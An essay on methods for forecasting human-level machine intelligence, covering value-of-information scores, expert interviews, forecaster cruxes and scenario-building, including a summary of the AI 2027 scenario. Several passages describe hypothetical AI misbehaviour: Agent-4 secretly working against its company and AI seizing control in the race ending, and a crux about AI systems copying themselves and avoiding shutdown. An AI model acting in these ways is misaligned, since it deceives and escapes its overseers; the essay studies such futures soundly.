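The second event would raise her forecast by 49 percentage points, compared with 24 for the first, but it has less than a third of the first event's value as an indicator because it will probably not happen. About a quarter of the first event's value comes from the chance that it does not happen, which a forecaster who watches only for breakthroughs would miss.

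Checking these numbers with the code printed in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives 0.0188 for the first indicator, because the code uses base-10 logarithms. The percentage of maximum is the same in any base.

The Kullback–Leibler measure treats a rise in the forecast from 1% to 11% as about eight times as large as a rise from 45% to 55%. Averaging the changes in percentage points may seem simpler, but it would treat the two rises as equal. There is also a theoretical reason to prefer Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that it can equal the value of information in a decision problem, which no ordinary distance between an old belief and a new one can do.

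### The interviews

McCaslin and colleagues used this measure to test questions drawn from interviews. The distant outcome in their study was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, so their scores don't show which events would be good indicators of the arrival of HLMI. The procedure can be used for either outcome.

They interviewed 21 experts on AI or its risks and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They offered each person $1,000 if one of their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions. The script in the study's appendix, with the corrections that the interviewers recommend, works as follows:

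1. Explain what a conditional tree is, using a drawing and an example from another subject. Mention any prize and ask for permission to record. This takes about five minutes.
2. Ask for the expert's current probability of the outcome. A rough number is fine, but it must not depend on a condition such as "if we do nothing". Ask what will drive the probability up or down, and agree on two or three dates for the tree.
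3. Take the earliest date and ask what could happen by then that would most raise the probability. The event must be at least 10% likely. Let the expert suggest ideas for five to ten minutes, and don't fill the silences.
4. Read the ideas back and ask the expert to pick the best one, or to join several with "and" or "or". Ask how likely the event is and what the probability of the outcome would be if it happened. Add the answers to the drawing and show it to the expert.
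5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the later dates, assuming that the earlier events have happened. Allow about 15 minutes per date.
6. Ask whom the expert disagrees with but respects, which may suggest further people to interview.
7. Complete the notes within an hour, while the conversation is still fresh.

The interviewers learned some of this from their mistakes. They forgot to ask how likely each event was, and they began with fixed dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070, which were too late for experts who expected rapid progress. Interviewees also tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, which usually have a low value of information (VOI). The interviewers always started with the earliest date but would like to test the reverse order, which would make the interview a form of backcasting.

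Experts could suggest ideas without writing exact questions. For each idea, a separate team drafted several versions of a question, considered how each could give a misleading yes or no, and chose one. This produced 75 questions.

Some experts' ideas changed a great deal as they were turned into questions. One expert wanted to know whether, by 2026, AI systems would be helping to develop AI systems or using AI tools to expand their own abilities, and gave academic review articles as an example. The answer to the finished question is yes if two of these three things happen: AI alone writes three review articles published in reasonably well-regarded journals, AI alone writes three commercial apps, and more than 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors say in a survey that they could not do their research without AI. The answer could be yes even if AI contributed nothing to AI research.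 It is therefore essential to have the expert check the final wording, as the team planned to do.

### What the ratings showed

Rating a question carefully takes about 20 minutes, so rating all 75 would have taken each person 25 hours. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on every question. They then carefully rated a selection that eventually included 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

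Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions, a difference unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = .025). Among later questions, they were on average 11 times as informative, but that difference could more easily have arisen by chance (p = .10).

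Eleven experts concerned about AI risk also rated some of the questions, with four to six people answering each one. The table gives the average percentage of maximum for six questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
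| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned (pursues the goals its developers intend) | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2040, AI reaches parity with human intelligence (platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The comparison is biased toward the interview method in two ways. Most of the interview questions had already been selected from the original 75, while the platform questions were simply the most popular ones that met a few conditions. Platform users also choose questions for many reasons, and the ones about robot football and AI-made films were not written to predict extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberate search for informative questions should be expected to do better. The study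 therefore shows that popularity is a poor guide to VOI, but not that interviews do better than less labor-intensive ways of looking for informative questions.

The headline result also comes only from the superforecasters. The concerned experts rated just two platform questions, but they ranked the one on parity with human intelligence third out of 13.

One person can also have a large effect on an average of eight. For the second question in the table, one superforecaster's answers gave a score of 25%. This forecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that response, the question's average falls from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the average for all seven near-term interview questions falls by about a third. McCaslin and colleagues kept it because an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction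 in a larger one. That is reasonable, but it makes the ranking of individual questions very uncertain, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

The question about aligned AI shows how a compound question can mislead. If no system that was both capable and aligned existed by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction risk by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The superforecasters may have assumed that there would be no capable systems. It would be better to ask separately whether capable systems exist and whether they are aligned.

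The study also tested a shortcut, in which five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well guessed which questions those experts would find informative. For the questions due by 2030, the colleagues' guesses had a strong negative correlation with the experts' actual ratings. The experts rated one question, chosen at random from the bottom half of the list, second highest.

### Setting it up for HLMI

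To apply the procedure to HLMI's arrival, the organisers would replace the question about extinction with one such as "Will HLMI exist by the end of 2035?" and attach the full definition of HLMI. They would recruit specialists in several routes to HLMI and choose early dates, such as the ends of 2028 and 2031. They should ask for events that would lower the probability as well as events that would raise it, because a map should also include signs that a route is failing.

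They must also rule out indicators that overlap with the outcome, as *The promise of conditional forecasting* recommends. "By 2031, AI does 95% of the tasks of human workers" would have a very high VOI, but mainly because it is nearly the same as the outcome.

Here are four possible indicators for the end of 2028, with invented numbers from a forecaster who gives HLMI a 40% chance by 2035.

| Indicator | Chance | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Percentage of maximum |
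|---|---|---|---|---|
| After six months in an office job, an AI system still follows corrections from its first week and has lost none of its earlier skills | 50% | 52% | 28% | 4.5% |
| A laboratory's AI systems run a research programme for three months without human researchers, and independent reviewers find the results as good as before | 30% | 61% | 31% | 5.8% |
| Robots wire ten new homes of different designs, and all ten pass the normal safety inspection | 20% | 72% | 32% | 7.9% |
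| A training run ten times as large as its predecessor brings no improvement on new kinds of task | 10% | 22% | 42% | 1.2% |

The robots score highest because this forecaster's HLMI includes manual work. If it included only desk work, she might learn almost nothing from watching them. The failed training run scores lowest mainly because she thinks it's unlikely. Someone who doubted that larger models would keep improving might give it a 50% chance and rank it first.

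Forecasters cannot simply add up these scores. Laboratories that solve continual learning may also find it easier to automate research, so a forecaster who has seen one happen will learn less from the other. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. On average, their probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. Four questions are probably about the limit, since each additional one doubles the number of combinations.

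VOI also differs from the arrow counts used to find canaries, because an indicator can have a high VOI without causing anything. A survey in which laboratory staff predict HLMI sooner than they did before might be very informative, even though the survey would not bring HLMI any closer.

### Questions that divide people

People who disagree about the future can use the same measure to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They called this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. The outcome was again a catastrophe, this time human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, caused by AI and beginning before 2100.

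The median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project and the median sceptic 80. Over that time, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with even the fall on the concerned side. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem.

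The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment and alignment research. Sceptics would learn more from the development of lethal technologies, or from seeing AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's near-term economic effects or from progress in many of its abilities.

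One of the best cruxes for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. If years of progress brought no such finding, the concerned group would worry less. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

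The Forecasting Research Institute's partial explanation is that if one question could remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Suppose an optimist gives HLMI a 60% chance by 2035, a pessimist gives it 20%, and both give some indicator a 50% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the optimist moves to 75% and the pessimist to 35%. If it doesn't, they move to 45% and 5%. The gap stays at 40 points either way. In general, when two people agree on how likely an indicator is, they can't expect the answer to narrow the gap between them on average.

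Now suppose they also disagree about how likely the indicator is. The optimist gives it a 70% chance, and would move their forecast to 69% if it happened and 39% if it didn't. The pessimist gives it a 20% chance, and would move to 44% or 14%. The gap between their forecasts will shrink to 25 points either way.

Near-term questions could therefore do little to resolve the two groups' disagreement if both expected much the same near future. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in an earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. The groups in the 2023 project even agreed about something close to HLMI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But they disagreed about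 what would follow, with the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future being 2045 and the sceptics' 2450.

People who disagree about routes to HLMI may find better cruxes, because those who expect scaling to be enough and those who expect to need a missing ingredient often make different predictions about the next few years. Each difference is a possible crux. People can also agree on a forecast now but disagree once they learn the answer to some other question. For example, Anna and her brother both gave her café a 60% chance of opening by summer, but the bank's reply was bound to push their forecasts apart. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question whose answer would have this effect a divergent crux.

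### How far to trust the scores

VOI is calculated from a forecaster's own beliefs, so it can't show whether those beliefs are right. Someone with a mistaken idea of how AI develops will choose the wrong indicators and give them high scores. The first real test of the extinction study will come in 2030, when researchers can check whether its participants change their forecasts as they said they would.

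Very small probabilities make the problem worse. The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25% in July 2023 and 0.94% in a survey that began in February 2024. Two people accounted for most of the rise, one moving from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. These changes were larger than most of the indicators would have caused, even though none of the indicators had yet been settled. Probabilities for HLMI are usually much higher, so this should be less of a problem for them.

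Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. McCaslin and colleagues found that people's first answers were often incoherent, implying that extinction together with the indicator was more likely than extinction overall. Survey software can catch this mistake, but it can't detect whether a coherent answer is good.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects more broadly that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability is not always the best way to express it. If a die has a star on one face and possibly on three others, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. A similar range can make VOI nearly useless. If the forecaster with the 17% forecast can say only that her first indicator would raise it to between 20% and 60%, the indicator's percentage of maximum could be anything from 0.2% to 29%. She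 should calculate both ends of the range before deciding that one indicator is better than another.

Even the direction of an update can be unclear. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the conditional trees study online, a reader asked why experts thought a harmful AI incident would make extinction more likely, since it might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had rated the question and that they may not have expected such an incident to provoke much of a response. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group said that incidents causing many deaths or heavy damage would lower their estimates. A serious accident could also shift HLMI forecasts in either direction, because it could show that AI systems were more capable than people thought and lead governments to slow development, so interviewers should ask about both effects.

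Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring to give forecasters quicker feedback. Two teams of proven forecasters each predict the other team's median answer, including its judgement of which questions are most informative, and can find out within days how well they did. This rewards careful thought about what other good forecasters would conclude, but it can't reveal a mistake that both teams share.

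### Generating questions with language models

The conditional trees study took more than 20 interviews, a team of question writers and many hours of ratings. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that future projects write only one or two questions per interview and try language models for some of the work.

An early test was encouraging but very small. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a session at a 2023 forecasting event where people wrote questions that would help to predict a distant outcome, such as the share of married couples in 2050 that will be same-sex. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task did the same. Judges who did not know whether a person or the model had written each question found the model's questions more informative on average.

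Language models can now write clear questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used web-searching AI agents to turn 2,500 news articles and company forecasts into 14,073 draft questions. Other agents checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could later find the answer. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of these could not be settled as written, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The system also found the answers itself, with an error rate of about 5%.

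This could save most of the labour of writing and settling questions, but it does not show which ones are worth asking. The checks did not measure VOI, so a clear question could pass even if it had no bearing on HLMI. Many of the questions were about regulation, court cases or hurricanes, and all were due to be settled within about three months.

The same study gives some support to the idea behind conditional trees. When an AI forecaster broke questions into smaller ones before answering, its average squared error fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement was modest and the questions were short-range, so nobody knows whether it would hold for events decades away.

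AI models may also be able to help opponents design tests. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues examined how models were used in a dispute between psychologists to organise information, structure the debate and suggest experiments.

The cheapest sensible way to choose branches for a map of HLMI is probably to interview a few specialists on each route and have a model turn each of their ideas into a dozen precise questions. A forecasting model could then discard the questions with very low value of information (VOI). People should still rate the rest, along with a random sample of the discarded questions. In the conditional trees study, such a sample included a question that the experts valued but the first round of selection had discarded.

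## Writing scenarios

A short list of indicators helps a forecaster notice which path the world is on, but it doesn't describe the path or show whether its events fit together. Forecasters write two kinds of scenarios to do both. A set of contrasting scenarios covers several futures briefly so that readers can test a plan against all of them. A narrative follows one path step by step, which makes it easier to see what is missing.

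Anna could use both a set of scenarios and a narrative to plan her café. Her set might contain three futures: she opens in a shop, she opens in a van, or she hasn't opened by the end of the summer. Before she buys an expensive coffee machine, she can check whether she would use it in each. If she wrote a narrative about running the van week by week, she would probably notice that she has nowhere to park it.

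The usual argument for sets of scenarios comes from the oil company Shell. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) recount in *Polyscene* that Shell's planners wrote several scenarios in the early 1970s. In one, oil-producing countries restricted supply, and in another, growth continued without a crisis. When the 1973 embargo began, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption, and they hadn't needed to believe it was likely to do so. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about defence planners, who prepare for dangerous contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are.

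### Counting the combinations

Morphological analysis is a way to build a set of scenarios without relying on whichever futures come to mind first. A group lists the main uncertainties and gives each one a few possible values. The group then removes combinations that don't make sense and chooses a handful of the rest that differ from one another. Here is an invented grid for HLMI.

| Uncertainty | Possible values |
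|---|---|
| What HLMI needs | Larger versions of current systems / one missing ingredient / a new design |
| Who does the decisive research | People / people and AI together / mostly AI |
| When HLMI arrives | By 2032 / 2033 to 2045 / after 2045 |
| Who leads | One developer / a few close rivals / many developers sharing open models |
| What governments do | Stay out / regulate / run the leading projects |

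Five uncertainties with three values each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The group checks pairs of values instead of reading all 243 combinations. There are ten pairs of uncertainties and nine pairs of values for each, which makes 90 checks. Striking out one pair of values removes 27 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can each take any of three values.

Suppose the group strikes out three pairs:

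- **A new design by 2032**, because there is too little time to find one and build it.
- **Larger versions of current systems after 2045**, because scaling would have succeeded or run out of money by then.
- **Many developers sharing open models while governments run the leading projects**, because governments would keep their best models secret.

Three times 27 is 81, but six combinations contain two of these pairs, so the group removes 75 and keeps 168.

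One member then objects to the first strike. People might need more than six years to find and build a new design, but AI systems that do most of the research might be faster. The group therefore restores the combinations in which AI does most of the research, which brings the total to 176. Checking pairs saves a lot of work, but a pair that looks impossible may be possible given a third value.

The group still has to choose. It might pick these four:

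| Scenario | Needs | Research by | Arrives | Leaders | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More of the same | Larger systems | People and AI | By 2032 | A few rivals | Stay out |
| The missing piece | One ingredient | People | 2033 to 2045 | Many, sharing | Regulate |
| Machine-made | A new design | Mostly AI | By 2032 | One developer | Run the projects |
| The long search | A new design | People | After 2045 | A few rivals | Regulate |

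The four scenarios together use every value in the grid at least once, and any two of them differ on at least three of the five uncertainties. All four assume that HLMI arrives, so the group should add a fifth in which it doesn't.

### From 512 combinations to five futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method between August 2024 and April 2025. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues published the resulting five scenarios in *Advanced AI* in July 2025.

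The team began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, and kept nine that it considered fairly independent of one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomously AI systems can work. Each of the nine either happens or doesn't:

- **Capability:** AI agents reliably do ordinary office tasks of more than five steps, and AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
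- **Safety:** guardrails prevent large-scale misuse, and developers have a way to align systems too capable for people to judge.
- **Leadership:** the United States leads China by less than a year, one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, and anyone can download a very powerful model.
- **Governments:** the United States and China back rival national projects, and at least 20 countries and regions agree to restrict the most powerful AI.

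Nine yes-or-no parameters give 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations. The team describes four rules for discarding some of them, which would leave 210.

Some rules serve purposes other than consistency. The team left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is sensible for a warning exercise, but it makes open models look worse than they would in a neutral sample of futures. Another rule excludes futures in which there is no international agreement, one developer is a year ahead of everyone, and America's lead over China is less than a year. The team considered this combination impossible, but by its own definitions it could happen if the leading developer were Chinese.

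The team then grouped the remaining combinations into ten narratives through internal discussion, looking for "must-have" scenarios. It therefore narrowed the combinations mostly by judgement. The grid mainly helped by making the team consider combinations it might otherwise have overlooked.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team excluded people with direct ties to industry. It says it borrowed from the Delphi method, although the experts also debated with one another online. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but after some expert feedback that rival powers might avoid direct conflict for a long time, it gave the arms race scenario two endings, one for each possibility.

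| Scenario | What happens | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | Larger models bring little improvement, and agents stay unreliable | Cheap AI spreads slowly enough for people to adapt, or criminals use open models for waves of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | Agents become very useful but need supervision, and a few American companies dominate | Digital workers bring growth but leave human workers behind, or governments can no longer challenge the companies |
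| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Progress continues under strict control, or competition undermines the pause |
| Arms Race | The United States and China back rival projects | War, or a long rivalry without one |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research, and progress accelerates | People lose control of AI, or many developers in many countries share the lead |

The two endings of the Plateau show how a set of scenarios can include a useful signpost. In 2027 a fictional company trains a model with five times as much computation as any earlier public model. If the model is only slightly better, investors leave and the industry turns to cheaper products. If it is much better, rivals copy the method, and hackers later remove the safeguards from an open version. Readers can watch for such a training run and see how much the model improves.

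The team chose not to give likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously. But without them, readers cannot tell a serious possibility from a remote one, and some may assume that five scenarios of similar length are equally likely. The scenarios also contain fairly little about routes to HLMI. Only two of the nine parameters directly concern what AI can do, and the scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few organisations control it.

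The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges several limits of its method. One or two months of AI progress can substantially change the expected trajectories, and the team left out many effects on particular sectors. Some perspectives may be underrepresented among the 20 experts. Some key experts were unavailable at first, and others could not take part throughout. Different people would also judge plausibility differently.

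### Adding a survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a much larger grid and asked more people to rate it. Their 14 dimensions fall into three groups. Six concern the technology, including its capability, the methods behind it and when it arrives. Three concern competition and risk, and five concern control, such as who develops the system and how strong international governance is. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. (They report 47 conditions, but their results list 46, which is the number that produces this total.)

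The researchers looked for respondents at AI companies, universities, research groups, defence and intelligence organisations, online forums and conferences. They received 79 completed surveys about how likely each condition was and 42 about how large its impact would be. Respondents' expertise ranged from basic knowledge to active work in the field, and those with only basic knowledge gave much more scattered ratings.

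The results suggest that respondents did not think the futures with the largest expected impact were the most likely. They gave a sudden jump in AI capability the highest impact rating, at 88 out of 100, but a likelihood of only 45. They thought general abilities were more likely to come from a network of AI systems (66) than from a single general system (51). They favoured a hybrid of current and new methods (72) over an entirely new method (60) or current methods alone (50).

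These ratings show which period respondents favoured, but they are not probabilities. Respondents gave advanced AI 42 for arriving within 20 years, 66 for 20 to 40 years and 43 for later than that. The three periods don't overlap, so their probabilities couldn't total more than 100%, but the ratings add up to 151.

To build scenarios, Kilian and colleagues removed inconsistent pairs of conditions, averaged the ratings in each remaining pair, and used a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages. This produced four futures: a slow one with AI more than 40 years away, a competitive one dominated by large companies, one in which general abilities emerge from networks of agents, and one with a sudden jump within 20 years.

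The clustering is the weakest part of the method. The algorithm groups conditions by their ratings, without any account of how one could lead to another, so it can combine conditions that have nothing to do with each other. In the competitive future, for example, safety standards and governance are fairly good despite the geopolitical rivalry. Kilian and colleagues see such unusual combinations as a benefit, and these combinations may be worth thinking about.

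### One path in detail

Even a consistent combination of values describes only where a path ends. Two people could choose the same five values from the invented grid and imagine completely different events leading to them, so a scenario also needs a narrative that sets out those events in order.

The best-known scenario for advanced AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025. It follows the path in which AI research is automated. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI agents to help with its research, and each agent helps build the next. The table shows how much faster the company's algorithms improve than they would if people worked without AI.

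| Date in the story | What happens | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps researchers write code | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 does research engineering almost as well as top experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 times |
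| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person | 50 times |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence far exceeds the best people at every cognitive task | Not given |

The story includes bottlenecks. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder at 30 times human speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because experiments still take computing power and Agent-3 is still weak at choosing which ones to run.

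The story also shows why the routes on a map overlap. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the model never really stops learning. In March 2027, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to invent a form of memory that stores thoughts as lists of numbers instead of text. These two advances look like the missing ingredients that other forecasters expect people to discover, but here AI systems do much of the research. Robots don't spread until 2028, so HLMI, which includes manual work, probably arrives after superintelligence.

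Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". They started from the present and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again, many times. According to the website, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Separate forecasts cover computing power, timelines, the speed of progress after coding is automated, security, and AI systems' goals.

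To estimate the time between two milestones, they first estimated how long people alone would need, then adjusted for help from AI. For example, if people would need four years and AI made the work ten times faster throughout, the step would take about five months.

The story's dates mostly did not come from these models, as Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode. The team took the figures for computing power directly from its forecast, which it had finished early. It did much of the modelling of timelines later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. That modelling helped to space out some milestones but otherwise served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. The models still give the story's dates some support.

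The story splits into two endings in October 2027, after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI systems gain control of the economy and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and produces systems that do what people want. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to show what success might look like, and worried that a single ending would seem too confident. Both endings share the same route to HLMI, because AI has already taken over AI research by October.

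Kokotajlo's median date for superhuman AI was 2027 when the project began, but it had moved later by publication, and *AI 2027* did not present 2027 as its authors' median. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* gave three median dates for a superhuman coder, 2028, 2030 and 2033, with ranges that began in 2026 or 2027 and ended in 2040 or after 2050.

They described 2027 as one of the most likely single years, which is compatible with a later median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 15%, 2028 13%, 2029 10%, 2030 8% and all later years together 49%, with no single later year above 8%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. Readers were likely to miss this difference because the title contains only one year. The authors later changed their dates, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) they estimated that events were moving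 about 70% to 90% as fast as in the story.

### What detail does to a forecast

Supporters of detailed narratives say the detail makes disagreement more useful. A critic of AI 2027 can argue that automated coders wouldn't speed up research fourfold, or that the company would notice Agent-4's behaviour sooner, which may be easier than explaining why "superhuman AI soon" is implausible. The AI Futures Project asked readers to write their own versions, starting from the point where they thought the story first went wrong, and planned to offer prizes for the best.

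Critics reply that detail makes a story more convincing and less probable at the same time. People who judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone commit the conjunction fallacy. Suppose a forecaster believes:

- AI automates AI research by 2030: 40%
- AI automates AI research by 2030, and China steals a leading model first: 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%

Every future that fits the second description also fits the first, so the second can never be more probable. But it can seem more probable, because the theft provides a reason for the race that follows. In the 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that even professional forecasters made this mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with the United States than another group gave to a break in relations alone.

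The survey by Kilian and colleagues could mislead readers in the same way. They rated the likelihood of a single general AI system at 51 and of a competitive transition to advanced AI at 55, then gave the pair the average, 53. If the ratings were probabilities, the chance of both happening could not exceed 51%.

The critics are right that a whole story becomes less probable with each added detail, just as the forecast for 2043 fell with each added condition. Lifland accepts this. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in AI 2027, although the team had tried to choose the most likely ones. He also told AXRP that a story feels more real and pressing to readers than an abstract argument. That helps to get people's attention, but it is also what worries the critics.

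The supporters are right that a low probability for the whole story is a weak objection to its main claim. Whatever happens will include many details that nobody would have thought likely. In the calculation above, 28 of the 40 percentage points for automated research come from futures without the theft, so showing that the theft was impossible would not refute the claim about research.

Removing one detail at a time helps show whether the conclusion depends on it. Without the theft, OpenBrain could still automate its research, though it would feel less pressure from China. The form of the AI systems' reasoning matters more. AI Futures Project says that if the systems still reason mostly in readable English when they automate research, bad behaviour will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more optimistic. Readers who doubt that AI systems will have stopped reasoning this way by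 then have a good reason to doubt the race ending, but not the route to HLMI.

A scenario that leaves out everything improbable can also be unlikely to come true. Lifland gave the example of a very surprising event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who always chose the more likely outcome would never include one, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67% (1 − 0.97<sup>36</sup>) if the months are independent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few surprises, although adding more would have given critics more improbable details to attack.

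A narrative should therefore give a probability for each of its main claims and note which details are only illustrations. AI 2027 does some of this. In its story, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything in about a year, but AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Readers can easily forget this range while reading an account organised by month.

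### Starting from a future people want

The Foresight Institute's Tool AI and d/acc pathways start from a desirable future rather than a forecast. In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that stay under human control and avoid building highly autonomous general ones. In the d/acc (defensive, decentralised acceleration) pathway, many groups share in developing AI and prioritise technologies that protect people.

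These pathways allow for a possibility that maps of technical obstacles tend to omit, that people might be able to build HLMI but choose not to, or choose to build it differently. They need a different test from a forecast, because showing that a future would be good doesn't show how to reach it. As in backcasting, the writer has to explain who would take each step and why. For Tool AI, the hardest thing to explain is probably why every leading developer would hold back when its rivals could gain so much by going ahead.

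AI 2027 ran into a similar problem. Its slowdown ending starts from the same crisis as the race ending and follows the path that seemed most likely to lead to people staying in control. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors also tried for a while to write a safer version, in which a pause of two or three months did not have to be enough to solve alignment. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because it required geopolitical assumptions that they found hard to believe. Others might still find one, but the attempt shows that international cooperation is the step a hopeful scenario most needs to explain.

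### Letting a computer find the set

Workshops usually produce only three to five narratives and have to start again when circumstances change. Abdelwahed and colleagues tried to solve both problems with Polyscene, a program that searches for scenarios.

An analyst first writes down the events that could occur, what must be true before each one, and what each one changes. The analyst also describes the present, what each actor wants, which uncertainties should distinguish the scenarios, and how many events a scenario may contain. The program then finds sequences of events that satisfy certain rules, such as that actors must have a reason for what they do, events must be connected, and the outcome must differ from the conventional expectation. It returns one sequence for each distinct outcome.

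Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's exercise. The two uncertainties are whether the oil producers stay united and whether war breaks out. With at most three events, there are 14 possible sequences, including one in which nothing happens. Two scenarios satisfy the rules. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally and the producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers' alliance splits and the economy grows.

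They also ran the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021, allowing up to five events. It returned eight outcomes, with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs of countries. Those five included all three pairs that went to war by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.

This is less impressive than it sounds. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three only about 2% of the time, but the program's starting data already listed Iran as hostile to both Israel and the United States. Abdelwahed and colleagues also chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they present the result as an illustration, not an independent test. In a second case, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program missed the factory stoppages of January 2024 because its model required six events before a stoppage could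 occur and the limit was five events.

Nobody seems to have used Polyscene to map paths to HLMI, but the method would suit the task. Unlike morphological analysis, it returns sequences of events, and a backward chain already contains much of the input it needs. For example, the event "developers scale up a method for continual learning" could require "the method works in a small model". When a laboratory reached a milestone, the mapmakers could change the starting point and rerun the search.

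But the program can only combine events that somebody has written down. Language models could suggest some of the missing events, and they are much better than the program at turning a sequence into a readable story. Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that stories written entirely by language models read smoothly but often contradict themselves. It would make sense to have the program find the sequences and a language model write them up. An editor would then need to check that the model hadn't added an event to make the story flow.

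## Scoring a map and revising it

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI until HLMI arrives, but forecasters can check a map's smaller claims sooner. These claims are the dates it gives for milestones, the order it puts them in, and the possible routes it lists for progress.

Suppose that by the end of April the bank has refused Anna's loan, she has bought a van, and she has passed the food hygiene inspection. She and her brother both initially gave a 60% chance that she would open by summer, and nobody knows yet whether she will. But they also wrote down probabilities for these three events, so those forecasts can already be compared.

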